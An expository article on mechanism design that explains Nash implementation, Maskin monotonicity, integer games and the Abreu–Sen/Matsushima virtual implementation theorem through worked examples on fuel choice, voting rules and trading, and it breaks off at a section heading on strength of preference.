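# Virtual implementation and trembling-hand reasoning: how small probabilities settle choices between equally good strategies

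## Rules, mechanisms and the problem of ties

Virtual implementation and trembling-hand reasoning are methods in game theory that rely on small probabilities. Virtual implementation is used to design collective decision procedures when the designer does not know what the participants want. The procedure almost always produces the intended outcome, but a small probability of a different outcome gives participants a reason to reveal what they know. Trembling-hand reasoning is used to predict how people will play a game whose rules are already in place, on the assumption that any player may, with a small probability, pick a strategy by mistake. Both methods face the difficulty that players often have several equally good strategies, and the usual definition of rational play does not determine which of them they will choose.

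Virtual implementation belongs to implementation theory, a part of mechanism design. Mechanism design starts from a desired outcome and looks for an institution that would produce it, whereas most economic theory starts from existing institutions and tries to explain or predict what they produce. Maskin's Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007), calls this the "engineering" side of economic theory. The field came out of an argument, fiercest in the 1930s, over whether central planning could match markets. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner thought it could, but Friedrich von Hayek and Ludwig von Mises disagreed. Leonid Hurwicz was frustrated that neither side had defined terms such as "decentralization", and he supplied definitions in papers of 1960 and 1972. Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, dates the theory of implementation from those papers.

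### What the planner wants and does not know

The *planner* is whoever designs the procedure without knowing the players' preferences, such as a government deciding on a highway or an auctioneer with a painting to sell. The players can also do the planner's job themselves, as in Serrano's example of a home owner and a contractor who write their own contract.

Maskin illustrates the planner's problem with an energy authority that must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Alice cares about convenience and Bob about safety, and their rankings of the fuels depend on how much weight they put on the future. They put little weight on it in state 1 and a great deal in state 2.

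| | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| Second | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| Third | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| Worst | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

A *state* is the full list of the players' true preferences, so each pair of columns describes one state. A *social choice rule* maps each state to the outcome or outcomes the planner wants there. A rule that always picks exactly one outcome is a *social choice function*. The authority's rule is a social choice function because it wants a fuel that both consumers rank first or second, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. The authority cannot simply order the right fuel because only Alice and Bob know the state.

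It can set up a *mechanism*, which consists of a set of messages for each player and a function from messages to outcomes. An obvious candidate is to have each consumer name the state. If both name state 1, they get oil, and if both name state 2, they get gas. If they disagree, a coin toss decides between oil and gas. The coin toss makes the outcome a *lottery*, a probability distribution over outcomes. Theorists usually assume that people rank lotteries by *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. If Alice's utility is 1 for gas and 0.6 for oil, her expected utility from an even chance of the two is 0.8.

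This mechanism fails because Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, while Bob prefers oil to gas in both. If Alice names state 2 instead of state 1, the chance of gas rises from 0 to one half when Bob names state 1, and from one half to 1 when he names state 2. She therefore names state 2 whichever state is true, and Bob always names state 1 for the same reason. Since they always disagree, the authority always tosses its coin and chooses the right fuel half the time.

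In Maskin's better mechanism, whose rules don't refer to states, Alice picks a row, Bob picks a column, and the authority supplies the fuel in the cell where they cross.

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Top | oil | coal |
| Alice: Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob does better with Left whichever row Alice picks, since he ranks oil above coal and nuclear above gas. Alice expects Left, so she prefers Top, which gives oil. In state 2, Alice does better with Bottom whichever column Bob picks. Bob expects Bottom and prefers gas to nuclear, so he picks Right. The authority gets the fuel it wanted in each state without learning which state it was.

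### Predicting what the players will do

That argument used a prediction of how Alice and Bob would behave. A *solution concept* is a general recipe for such predictions: given a mechanism and a state, it picks out the messages that players will send. Most solution concepts rest on the idea of a *best response*. Suppose a player has a belief p about what the others will do, with p(t) the probability of their choosing the combination of strategies t. Strategy s is a best response to that belief if, for every other strategy s′ the player has,

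Σ p(t) · u(s, t) ≥ Σ p(t) · u(s′, t),

where u is the player's utility and the sums run over everything the others might do. In state 1, Top is Alice's best response to the belief that Bob will go Left.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a list of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. Top and Left form one in state 1. A player who changes strategy alone cannot gain, but may do equally well (Osborne 2025, *Models in Political Economy*).

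Some strategies look bad even without any belief about what the other players will do. A *strictly dominated strategy* does worse than some other strategy whatever the others do, as Right does for Bob in state 1. A *weakly dominated strategy* never does better than some other strategy and sometimes does worse. For example, staying home from a two-candidate election is weakly dominated for a citizen who has a favourite and loses nothing by voting. A vote for the favourite never hurts, and it helps when the other votes are tied.

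The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) sets out the standard result that a strategy is strictly dominated (possibly by a random mixture of other strategies) exactly when no belief about the other players makes it a best response. Rational players therefore never use strictly dominated strategies. A weakly dominated strategy, however, can be a best response for a player who is certain that the cases in which it does worse will not arise.

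### Why one good equilibrium is not enough

*Full implementation* means that in every state the predicted outcomes are exactly those the rule selects. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) splits this requirement into two conditions. Every outcome the planner wants must be the outcome of some equilibrium, and no equilibrium may lead to an outcome the planner does not want. *Partial implementation* requires only at least one good equilibrium in each state and allows bad ones alongside it.

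Partial implementation is often very easy when the players all know the state. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) describes a mechanism for three or more players in which everyone reports the state and the planner ignores a single dissenter. Truthful reporting is a Nash equilibrium because nobody can change the outcome by lying alone. For the same reason, almost any lie is also an equilibrium if everybody tells it. If Alice and Bob had a neighbour, Carol, and all three reported state 1 when the truth was state 2, the authority would supply oil. Alice ranks oil last in state 2, but she could not change the outcome by reporting the truth on her own.

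A simple trading mechanism has the same weakness. Each player starts with some goods (an endowment) and names an allocation of everybody's goods. If all name the same allocation, they receive it; otherwise they keep their endowments. Suppose Ann has two loaves and Ben has two cheeses, and each would rather have one of each. If both name the one-for-one swap, neither wants to change, since disagreement would undo the trade. This is the equilibrium the planner wants. But if Ben names "no trade", Ann keeps her loaves whatever she names, so "no trade" is as good a message for her as any other. The same holds for Ben if Ann names "no trade". Both naming "no trade" is therefore also an equilibrium, even though both would prefer the swap.

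There are many more equilibria. Any allocation that nobody ranks below their own endowment is an equilibrium outcome if everyone names it, including lopsided trades that leave one side barely better off. If three traders name three different allocations, again nobody trades, and this is also an equilibrium because no trader can produce agreement alone by naming a different allocation.

Players might find the good equilibrium without help. Serrano notes that telling the truth is a natural focal point in many mechanisms and cites experimental evidence that players can learn it. There is less reason to expect this in the trading mechanism, where no message is truer than another and keeping what one has is at least as obvious as any particular trade. A planner who relies on players finding the good equilibrium also has to trust them to coordinate, since nothing in the mechanism makes them do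 so.

A more demanding solution is to look for mechanisms in which every player has a *dominant strategy*, one that is a best response whatever the others do. Maskin and Sjostrom regard multiple equilibria as much less worrying in such mechanisms, and Serrano's proof for strict preferences shows why. If a player has two dominant strategies, both are best responses to whatever the others do, so the player is indifferent between the outcomes they produce. A player with strict preferences is never indifferent between two different outcomes, so both strategies must produce the same outcome and the tie is harmless.

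Such mechanisms are scarce. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if a social choice function can select at least three different outcomes and players may rank the outcomes in any strict order, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy only if the function is dictatorial, meaning that it always gives one fixed player that player's favourite. This is the main reason for working with Nash equilibrium instead. Nash equilibrium admits many more rules, but it also brings back harmful ties. The rules must still satisfy Maskin's monotonicity condition, which requires that an outcome selected in one state stay selected in any state where it has not fallen in anyone's ranking.

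### Best-response agents and the three voters

A *best-response agent* picks a strategy that maximises its expected payoff given its belief about the other agents, and the theory assumes nothing more about it. In a *tie*, two or more strategies are best responses, and any of them satisfies this definition.

Some ties occur only because the payoffs and probabilities happen to balance. In a game that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Ann and Bob each get 2 if they both choose one option, 1 if they both choose the other, and nothing if they choose differently. If Ann thinks Bob will choose the lower-paying option with probability 2/3, she expects 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 from the higher-paying option and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 from the lower-paying one, so every strategy available to her is a best response. Raising one of the payoffs slightly would break this tie.

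Voting produces ties that are harder to remove. Suppose three voters choose between a and b by majority, nobody may abstain, and each voter gets a payoff of 1 from a and 0 from b. One voter's payoffs then depend on the other two votes as follows.

| | Others both vote a | Others split | Others both vote b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vote b | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A vote for b is weakly dominated because it never does better than a vote for a and does worse when the other two voters split. All three voting for b is still a Nash equilibrium. Each voter expects the other two to vote for b, so the last column applies and both rows give 0. Raising the value of a from 1 to a million would not change this, because b wins however that voter votes.

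Five of the eight ways the three can vote are equilibria. Two of these are unanimous votes, one for a and one for b. In the other three, a gets two votes and b gets one, and the voter who chose b has no reason to switch because a wins regardless. Profiles with one vote for a and two for b are not equilibria, because either b voter would gain by switching. Majority voting therefore partially implements the rule "choose what most voters prefer" in Nash equilibrium, but does not fully implement it, even in a state where all the voters have the same preferences.

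The same problem arises with more than two alternatives. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014) notes that under plurality voting with at least three voters, every alternative wins in some Nash equilibrium, even one that all the voters like least. Osborne finds it implausible that people would vote for what they like least, as they do in some of these equilibria, and most readers will agree. But the reason it is implausible lies outside the definition of Nash equilibrium, which treats each voter as certain of what the others will do.

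Ties also cause trouble outside voting, and theorists who study best responses often have to add an assumption to handle them. Earlier work on repeated best-response play gave each player a private ordering of strategies for breaking ties. *Imperfect best-response mechanisms* (2012) builds on that work and notes that suitable changes to the payoffs would have the same effect. In fictitious play, a learning process in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the opponent's past choices, the way players break ties can determine whether play converges. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives a game in which play converges if a player always takes the first strategy on the list of best responses, but oscillates under other simple rules.

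Another addition is a motive that operates only in ties. Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, review work on "partial honesty", the assumption that a player deceives the planner only when telling the truth would prevent a material gain. This small assumption can enlarge the set of rules that a planner can implement.

In the three-voter example, one remedy is to change the mechanism slightly, so that a single vote has a small probability of affecting the result even when the other two agree. The other is to keep majority voting and assume slightly more about the voters, for instance that each allows for a small chance that the others will make a mistake when voting.

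## Why many rules cannot be implemented exactly in Nash equilibrium

Majority voting does not fully implement the rule "choose what most voters prefer", but another mechanism does, without using small probabilities. For many other rules, no mechanism works in Nash equilibrium. Monotonicity comes close to separating the rules that can be implemented in Nash equilibrium from those that cannot.

### Monotonicity and why it is necessary

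Write F(θ) for the set of outcomes that a social choice rule F selects in state θ, and uᵢ(a, θ) for player i's utility from outcome a in that state. F is monotonic if the following holds for every outcome a and every pair of states θ and θ′:

Suppose a is in F(θ). If, for every player i and outcome b, uᵢ(a, θ) ≥ uᵢ(b, θ) implies uᵢ(a, θ′) ≥ uᵢ(b, θ′), then a is in F(θ′).

The middle clause is the exact meaning of "a has fallen in nobody's ranking". An equivalent form starts from the case where the rule drops a:

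If a is in F(θ) but not in F(θ′), then for some player i and outcome b, uᵢ(a, θ) ≥ uᵢ(b, θ) and uᵢ(b, θ′) > uᵢ(a, θ′).

So the rule may drop a only if some player now prefers an outcome b to a and did not before. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* calls this player the "whistle-blower" and b the "test allocation".

Full implementation requires monotonicity. To prove this, suppose a mechanism fully implements F, and F selects a in θ but not in θ′. Then some list of messages is a Nash equilibrium in θ and produces a. The same messages produce a in θ′, because the planner's function from messages to outcomes does not depend on the state. But they cannot be an equilibrium in θ′, because F does not select a there. So some player i must gain in θ′ by switching to another message, which produces an outcome b that i prefers to a. Player i could have made the same switch in θ, where the original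 messages were an equilibrium, so i did not prefer b to a in θ. Monotonicity requires that such a player and outcome exist.

In the two-by-two mechanism that worked for Alice and Bob, nuclear power is the outcome b in both cases. If they play Top and Left in state 2, they get oil, and Alice gains by switching to Bottom, which gives nuclear, though the same switch would hurt her in state 1. If they play Bottom and Right in state 1, they get gas, and Bob gains by switching to Left, which also gives nuclear, though the same switch would hurt him in state 2.

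Maskin also gives a version of the energy problem that no mechanism can solve. Bob ranks nuclear first, then oil, coal and gas, in both states. Alice ranks gas first and oil second in both states, but she prefers coal to nuclear in state 1 and nuclear to coal in state 2. The authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear in state 2. Suppose some mechanism had an equilibrium that gave oil in state 1. Gas is the only fuel Alice prefers to oil in either state, so if she could not profitably deviate in state 1, she cannot in state 2. Bob's preferences are the same in both states, so he will not deviate either. Oil is therefore still an equilibrium outcome in state 2, where the authority wants nuclear.

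Serrano shows that King Solomon's rule, which gives a baby claimed by two women to its mother, fails in the same way. The mother would rather let the other woman have the baby than see it cut in half, while the impostor would rather see it cut in half than let the mother have it. Suppose the state changes from one in which the first woman is the mother to one in which the second woman is. Giving the baby to the first woman remains the first woman's favourite outcome. The second woman ranked that outcome below cutting the baby in half when she was the impostor, but ranks it above now that she is the mother. The outcome has not fallen in either woman's ranking, yet Solomon no longer wants to choose it.

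### Maskin's mechanism

The near-converse is the main result of *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin 1999), which had circulated since 1977. With at least three players, a planner can fully implement any rule that satisfies monotonicity and *no veto power*. No veto power means that the rule selects an outcome whenever all the players, or all but one, rank it at the top.

This second condition is automatically satisfied when the players are dividing goods that they all want, because no two of them can agree on the best division. In voting, it can fail. Suppose three voters rank four candidates under the Borda rule, where a first place earns four points, a second place three, and so on. If two voters rank b first and a second, while the third ranks a first and b last, a beats b by 10 points to 9, so the rule does not choose b even though two of the three voters like b best.

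In the mechanism as Serrano presents it, each player names an outcome, a state and a whole number, 0 or higher. Three rules turn these messages into an outcome.

1. If everyone names the same outcome a, the same state θ and the number 0, and F selects a in θ, the outcome is a.
2. If all but one do this, the dissenter gets the outcome they name, unless they would prefer it to a in state θ, the state the others named. In that case the outcome is a.
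3. In all other cases, the player who names the highest number gets the outcome they name, and a fixed order of players breaks ties.

Suppose Carol joins Alice and Bob in the original energy problem, and her favourite is coal in both states. Suppose also that state 1 is the true state and all three name oil, state 1 and the number 0. Alice would like gas, but she can't get it under rule 2 because she prefers gas to oil in state 1. She could switch to coal or nuclear, but she likes both less than oil. Bob and Carol could likewise switch only to options they like less than oil, so honest agreement is an equilibrium.

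Suppose the true state is 2 and all three still name oil and state 1. In the simpler mechanism that ignored a single dissenter, Alice could not change the outcome. Here she can ask for nuclear. Someone with Alice's state 1 preferences would prefer oil to nuclear, so she gets nuclear under rule 2, and it is her favourite fuel in state 2. Monotonicity guarantees that whenever everyone agrees on a lie that leads to an unwanted outcome, at least one player can profit by exposing it in this way.

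In the remaining cases, where the players disagree, everyone except a lone dissenter can get their favourite outcome by naming a higher number than anybody else. Such a disagreement can be an equilibrium only if all of these players are already getting their favourite, and then the no-veto-power condition ensures that the rule selects it. Alice, Bob and Carol never share a favourite, so no disagreement among them is an equilibrium.

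The same mechanism implements majority rule over two alternatives when the number of voters is odd, at least three, and nobody is indifferent. If three voters all prefer *a* but submit the same false report that most of them prefer *b*, that report must describe at least two of them as preferring *b*, and either of those two can get *a* by asking for it.

With only two players, rule 2 fails because the planner cannot tell which of them is the dissenter. Maskin and Sjostrom state that if two players may have any strict rankings, a rule that never selects an outcome when both prefer another can be fully implemented in Nash equilibrium only if it is dictatorial. This result does not apply to the original energy problem because that problem has only two states. In bargaining, *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) shows that its "compromise rule" violates monotonicity, and cites Hannu Vartiainen's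 2007 result that no bargaining solution that is both efficient and symmetric between the players can be implemented in Nash equilibrium.

For three or more players, monotonicity is necessary but not quite sufficient. Adding no veto power makes it sufficient, but that is more than a planner needs. For example, the rule "select everything that nobody ranks below the status quo" lets any single player block a change, but Maskin and Sjostrom show that it is implementable. In 1992 Vladimir Danilov found a stronger form of monotonicity that is both necessary and sufficient, as *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) recounts. Maskin and Sjostrom add that this result holds when the players may have any strict rankings.

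### The objection to integer games

Rule 3 is an *integer game*, and it has drawn more criticism than the rest of the mechanism. When players want different outcomes, whoever is losing can win by naming a higher number, so no list of numbers is an equilibrium. The proof uses this fact to exclude bad outcomes in the disagreement region, but it does not show what people would do in such a contest.

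An agent may have no best response. Suppose Alice believes that the highest number among her rivals will be 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8, and so on. If she names n, she outbids them with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Naming n + 1 is always better than naming n, so no number is best, and we cannot predict her choice by assuming that she plays a best response.

The game can be made finite by using a *modulo game*, in which each of n players names a number from 1 to n, and the remainder when the planner divides the sum by n determines who gets their way. Best responses now exist, but so do unwanted equilibria in which players randomise. Suppose four players each have a different favourite, and each names it along with a random number from 1 to 4. Each player wins with probability 1/4 whatever number they choose, so nobody gains by changing, and the outcome is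 a random player's favourite. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a modified mechanism that removes bad randomised equilibria, but it uses the unlimited integer game again.

Serrano defends integer games as only a method of proof, used to establish which rules are implementable at all, and says that a planner with a specific problem can usually find a more realistic mechanism. This seems fair, but it means we can infer little from the theorem about whether a given rule would work among real people. The objection to integer games does not affect the proof that monotonicity is necessary, which uses no integer game, so a more natural mechanism would not help a rule that fails this condition.

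### Voting rules that fail

Many rules do fail it. In the following example, with three voters and three candidates, only the third voter's ranking changes.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | a, b, c | c, a, b | b, c, a | a, b and c |
| After | a, b, c | c, a, b | c, b, a | c |

Before the change, the three candidates are in symmetric positions, so a rule that treats voters and candidates alike has to select all of them. After it, two of the three voters rank c first. But a has not fallen in any voter's ranking, since voter 3 ranked a last both before and after. Monotonicity would therefore require the rule to keep selecting a.

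The planner cannot use voter 3's change of mind because it gives voter 3 no new reason to deviate. If an equilibrium produced a before the change, voter 3 must have had no message that would produce b or c, the two candidates voter 3 preferred to a. Voter 3 still prefers only those two to a and still cannot obtain either, so the equilibrium survives. Lotteries can make the swap of b and c useful to the planner. Another option is to use a solution concept that excludes more than Nash equilibrium does.

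Most familiar voting rules behave as in the table. Under plurality rule, each candidate has one first-place vote before the change, and c has two after it. Under the Borda rule, each candidate has six points before the change, and afterwards c has seven, a has six and b has five. The Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals a candidate beats in head-to-head majority votes, goes from a three-way tie to a win for c alone.

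Maskin and Sjostrom report that picking one of the tied candidates does not solve the problem for these three rules either, and the example shows why. If the planner picks b, voter 2 could change from c, a, b to a, c, b, which makes a the sole winner although b has not fallen in any voter's ranking. If the planner picks c, voter 1 could change from a, b, c to b, a, c, which makes b the sole winner although c has not fallen.

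The restriction is nearly as severe as it could be if the rule must always select exactly one outcome. The Muller–Satterthwaite theorem of 1977 covers such rules, called social choice functions, when voters may have any strict rankings. Klaus and Bochet, in *The relation between monotonicity and strategy-proofness*, describe it as an equivalence between monotonicity and *strategy-proofness*, which means that no voter can ever gain by reporting a false ranking.

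If a function is monotonic, no voter can gain by reporting a false ranking. To see why, suppose a voter's true ranking leads to a, but a false one would lead to b, which the voter prefers. Now consider a third ranking, with b first and a second. Changing the false ranking to the third moves nothing above b, so a monotonic function still selects b. Changing the true ranking to the third moves nothing above a, because only b is above a and it already was, so the function must also select a. This is a contradiction, because the function selects only one outcome.

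A monotonic function is therefore strategy-proof, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it is dictatorial if it can select at least three alternatives. In a single-winner election with three or more candidates and no limits on how voters may rank them, the planner can implement no more rules in Nash equilibrium than in dominant strategies.

The gains come from rules that select several outcomes, or from settings where the planner can exclude some preferences in advance. The rule that rejects an outcome only if everybody prefers some other one is monotonic and satisfies no veto power, so Maskin's mechanism implements it. But it gives little guidance, because it selects each voter's favourite outcome. A stricter rule would reject an outcome if another were better for one voter and no worse for the rest, but this rule is not monotonic when voters can be indifferent. Suppose it selects a while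 one voter prefers b, and then all the other voters become indifferent between a and b. Nobody ranks a lower than before, so monotonicity requires the rule to keep selecting a. Yet the rule must now reject a, because b is better for one voter and no worse for the others.

### The Walrasian rule at the boundary

Economists often assume that everyone wants more of every good, which excludes many preferences and makes monotonicity easier to satisfy. The *Walrasian rule* selects the allocations that a competitive market would produce, where everyone gets the best bundle they can afford at the same prices and the bundles add up to what is available. This rule is monotonic if all such allocations give everyone some of every good, but it can fail to be monotonic if some of them leave someone without one of the goods.

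Suppose Ann starts with two loaves and three cheeses, and Ben with two loaves and one cheese. At a price of one cheese per loaf, Ann buys both of Ben's loaves. She now has four loaves and one cheese, Ben has three cheeses, and neither wants to trade further at that price. Then Ann's tastes change so that she would give up her last cheese for a fifth loaf, but her ranking of bundles with up to four loaves stays the same. She can afford the fifth loaf, so the market no longer clears at the old price, and no other price leads to the same trade. The Walrasian rule therefore no longer selects this allocation. But only four loaves exist, so the allocation has not fallen in Ann's ranking relative to anything the planner could supply, and no mechanism can offer her the bundle that would reveal her change of taste.

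The usual fix is the *constrained* Walrasian rule, which lets consumers choose only among affordable bundles no larger than the economy's total supply. Ann's wish for a fifth loaf then makes no difference. Maskin and Sjostrom describe this as the smallest monotonic rule that contains the Walrasian rule. With three or more consumers, it is fully implementable in Nash equilibrium.

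## Virtual implementation: the definition and the theorem

The energy authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. Alice ranks gas first and oil second in both states, and only her ranking of coal and nuclear changes. Bob ranks nuclear first, then oil, coal and gas in both states. With these preferences, no mechanism can give the authority exactly what it wants, but it can get very close if it accepts a small chance of coal in state 1. Alice again picks a row and Bob a column.

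| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Top | oil with probability 0.97, coal with probability 0.03 | coal |
| Alice: Bottom | oil with probability 0.97, nuclear with probability 0.03 | nuclear |

Whichever column Bob picks, the only difference between Alice's two rows is that Top gives coal where Bottom gives nuclear. She prefers coal in state 1, so Bottom is strictly dominated there. In state 2 she prefers nuclear, so Top is strictly dominated. Bob can work this out, so in state 1 he expects Top and picks Left, because he prefers a 97% chance of oil to coal for certain. In state 2 he expects Bottom and picks Right, which gives him his favourite fuel. The authority gets oil with probability 0.97 in state 1 and nuclear for certain in state 2, and neither state has any other equilibrium.

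If the authority removes the 3% chance, so that both cells on the left give oil for certain, the mechanism stops working. In state 2, Alice is then indifferent between her rows when she expects Left, and Bob prefers Left when he expects Top. Top and Left therefore becomes a second equilibrium in state 2, and it gives oil. The 3% chance prevents this by breaking Alice's tie, as any positive probability would.

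### What counts as close

Suppose there are K basic alternatives and the planner can choose any lottery over them. Write p = (p₁, …, p_K) for the lottery that gives alternative k the probability p_k. The distance between two lotteries p and q is

d(p, q) = √[(p₁ − q₁)² + … + (p_K − q_K)²].

In Maskin and Sjostrom's definition, two rules F and G are *ε-close* if, in every state θ, one can match the lotteries in F(θ) one to one with those in G(θ) so that matched lotteries lie within ε of each other. Because the matching is one to one, G must have a counterpart for every lottery in F(θ). If F selects both a and b, a rule that selects only a lottery near a is not close to F, because it has nothing to match with b.

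A rule F is *virtually implementable* in Nash equilibrium if, for every ε > 0, there is a rule G that is ε-close to F and that some mechanism fully implements in Nash equilibrium. The definition therefore concerns a family of mechanisms rather than a single one. In the energy example, the distance between oil for certain and the lottery in the top left cell is √(0.03² + 0.03²), or about 0.042. To get within 0.01, the authority could cut the chance of coal to 0.007 and use the same table.

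The planner first chooses a positive ε, as small as it likes, and then builds a mechanism for that ε that must work in every state. By the time anyone plays, ε is a fixed part of the mechanism. This order matters because a single mechanism whose equilibrium outcomes were within every positive margin of F would implement F exactly, which is impossible for many rules.

Closeness also describes the lottery before the draw rather than the outcome drawn. In state 1, the authority will still end up with coal instead of oil about once in 33 times.

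In virtual implementation, players optimise exactly, however small the gain, and only the outcome is approximate. This differs from approximate equilibrium, in which players settle for strategies that are almost as good as their best ones. Settling in this way can undermine virtual implementation. When Alice expects Left in state 2, choosing Bottom gains her only 3% of the difference in utility between nuclear and coal. If she ignored gains of that size, the unwanted equilibrium would return.

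Every equilibrium in every state has to produce an outcome near one the planner wants, so ε does not measure the chance that the players will land on a bad equilibrium. Majority voting does not virtually implement "choose what most voters prefer", because it still has a bad unanimous equilibrium.

### The theorem

Hitoshi Matsushima in 1988, and Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen in 1991, showed that this relaxation removes almost all of the restrictions that monotonicity imposes. In *Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium*, Abreu and Sen treat a social choice rule as a map from the players' preferences to lotteries over a finite set of alternatives. They show that with at least three players and mild conditions on preferences, every such rule is virtually implementable in Nash equilibrium.

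The result has two versions, which differ in how much information about preferences the rule may use. In the simpler version, players have strict rankings of the K alternatives and the rule depends only on those rankings. Their preferences over lotteries must be *monotone*, which means that moving probability from one alternative to a higher-ranked one always makes the lottery better for that player. This condition is unrelated to Maskin's monotonicity, which is a property of rules. Players need not maximise expected utility.

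In the second version, players maximise expected utility, and the rule's selection may depend on how strongly they prefer one alternative to another. The rule must be *ordinal* with respect to lotteries, which means its selection can differ between two states only if at least one player ranks some pair of lotteries differently. No player may be indifferent among all the alternatives in any state.

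Ordinality is necessary as well as sufficient under these conditions. If each player's ranking of lotteries is the same in two states, every mechanism has the same equilibria in both, so no planner can make the outcomes differ. This excludes the rule "choose the alternative with the highest total utility". Suppose Ann gets 2 from a and 0 from b, while the others together get 3 more from b than from a. The rule chooses b. If Ann's utilities double, the rule chooses a, because her gain of 4 from a exceeds the others' gain of 3 from b. But doubling her utilities doesn't change her choice between any two lotteries. A planner could use total utility only after fixing a common scale, for instance by setting each player's worst alternative to 0 and best to 1.

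### The proof

The proof replaces F with a nearby rule G, shows that G is monotonic and satisfies no veto power, and then applies Maskin's mechanism to G.

**Mixing.** For each lottery p that F selects in state θ, let G select

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1/K, …, 1/K).

The planner follows F with probability 1 − ε and draws an alternative uniformly at random with probability ε. The distance from p to the uniform lottery is always less than 1, and the distance from p to q is ε times that, so G is ε-close to F. Every alternative has probability at least ε/K under G.

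**Building a test lottery.** Suppose G selects q in state θ but not in state θ′. In the version with rankings, some player i must have a different ranking in θ′, since otherwise F and G would not have changed. Player i therefore ranks some alternative x above another alternative y in θ, but y above x in θ′. Moving a probability of ε/(2K) from x to y in q produces another lottery, because q gives x a probability of at least ε/K. Since preferences are monotone, player i likes the new lottery less than q in θ and more than q in θ′.

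This lottery is a *test lottery*, meaning that a player prefers it to the current outcome in one state but not in another. Monotonicity requires such a player and lottery to exist whenever a rule drops an outcome. Player i and this lottery meet that requirement, so G is monotonic.

The alternatives x and y can be any two whose order has changed, whether or not F selects either of them. Under exact implementation, the planner could use a change of preference only if it involved the selected outcome. Mixing gives every alternative at least a small probability in every outcome, so a change anywhere in a player's ranking affects how that player compares the outcome with others near it.

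For expected utility, the same construction works with lotteries in place of x and y. Suppose player i liked lottery r at least as much as lottery s in θ, and strictly prefers s in θ′. Change q to q + λ(s − r) for a small λ > 0. Player i's expected utility changes by

λ[uᵢ(s) − uᵢ(r)],

which is zero or negative in θ and positive in θ′. Setting λ = ε/(2K) keeps all the probabilities positive. Maskin and Sjostrom give the geometric form of this argument. Under expected utility, indifference surfaces are flat and parallel, so if a player's preferences change at all, they change in the neighbourhood of every lottery that gives each alternative some probability.

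The assumption about indifference ensures that a reversal in the right direction exists. If player i became indifferent among everything in θ′, and nobody else's preferences changed, then no player would strictly prefer a lottery to q unless they already did before the change, so the old equilibrium would still be an equilibrium.

**No veto power.** The planner now allows only lotteries that give every alternative a positive probability. No player has a favourite among these, because moving a little probability from the player's worst alternative to the best always gives a better lottery. The no-veto-power condition applies only to outcomes that players rank at the top, so it holds automatically.

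With three or more players, Maskin's mechanism therefore fully implements G in Nash equilibrium. Since ε was arbitrary, F is virtually implementable.

The last step excludes equilibria in which players disagree, but it does so because best responses fail to exist. Once the planner has banned sure outcomes, even the winner of the integer game has no best request, because a slightly better lottery is always available. This would be true even if the planner capped the numbers. Maskin and Sjostrom say that their short proof does not do justice to the original papers, whose mechanisms are better behaved. Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, then used only finite mechanisms, and Jain and Lombardi (2018), in *Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium*, extended that approach to rules that may select several outcomes.

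### The voting example

We can now easily repair the three-voter example in which plurality, Borda and Copeland failed. When voter 3's ranking changed from b, c, a to c, b, a, the rule stopped choosing a, although voter 3 ranked a last both times.

Let ε = 0.03. With three candidates, the uniform part of the mixture gives each a probability of 0.01. The planner therefore replaces "a for certain" with a lottery that picks a with probability 0.98, and moves a probability of ε/(2K) = 0.005 from b to c to build the test lottery.

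| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed version of a | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Test lottery | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

Voter 3 prefers the mixed version of a to the test lottery when the voter's ranking is b, c, a, but prefers the test lottery when the ranking is c, b, a. Suppose voter 3's first choice is worth 1, the second 0.6 and the last 0. The mixed version of a is then worth 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.016 under either ranking, while the test lottery is worth 0.014 under b, c, a and 0.018 under c, b, a.

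Suppose voter 3's ranking has changed, but all three voters report the old rankings and name the mixed version of a. If voter 3 dissents and asks for the test lottery, the planner grants it under rule 2 of Maskin's mechanism, because a voter with the reported ranking b, c, a would be worse off with it. Voter 3 gains, so the false reports are not an equilibrium.

The planner can run this check without knowing anyone's utilities. It can limit dissenters to lotteries that shift probability to outcomes lower in their reported ranking. With monotone preferences, an honest report is then safe.

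The shift has to shrink with ε, because moving a fixed amount such as 1/(2K), which is one sixth here, would leave b with a negative probability when ε is small. At ε = 0 nothing can be moved from b to c, because b has probability zero. The only possible change is to take probability from a, and voter 3 welcomes that under both rankings, so it can't reveal which one is true. The nearby rules are therefore monotonic for every positive ε, even though the rule they approach isn't.

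A smaller ε gives a smaller incentive. Voter 3 gains 0.002 by exposing the lie when ε is 0.03, but only 0.00002 when ε is 0.0003. In the theory, both are strict gains and work equally well. In the survey *A crash course in implementation theory*, Jackson (2001) is more critical of what virtual implementation assumes.

The same method works if the planner breaks ties to get a single winner. This is consistent with the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem. The theorem leaves only dictatorships when players may rank the outcomes in any strict order, but the outcomes here are lotteries, and monotone preferences exclude most rankings of them. For example, a voter who ranks b above c cannot prefer the test lottery to the mixed version of a, and the planner relies on this.

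### Rules that depend on strength of preference

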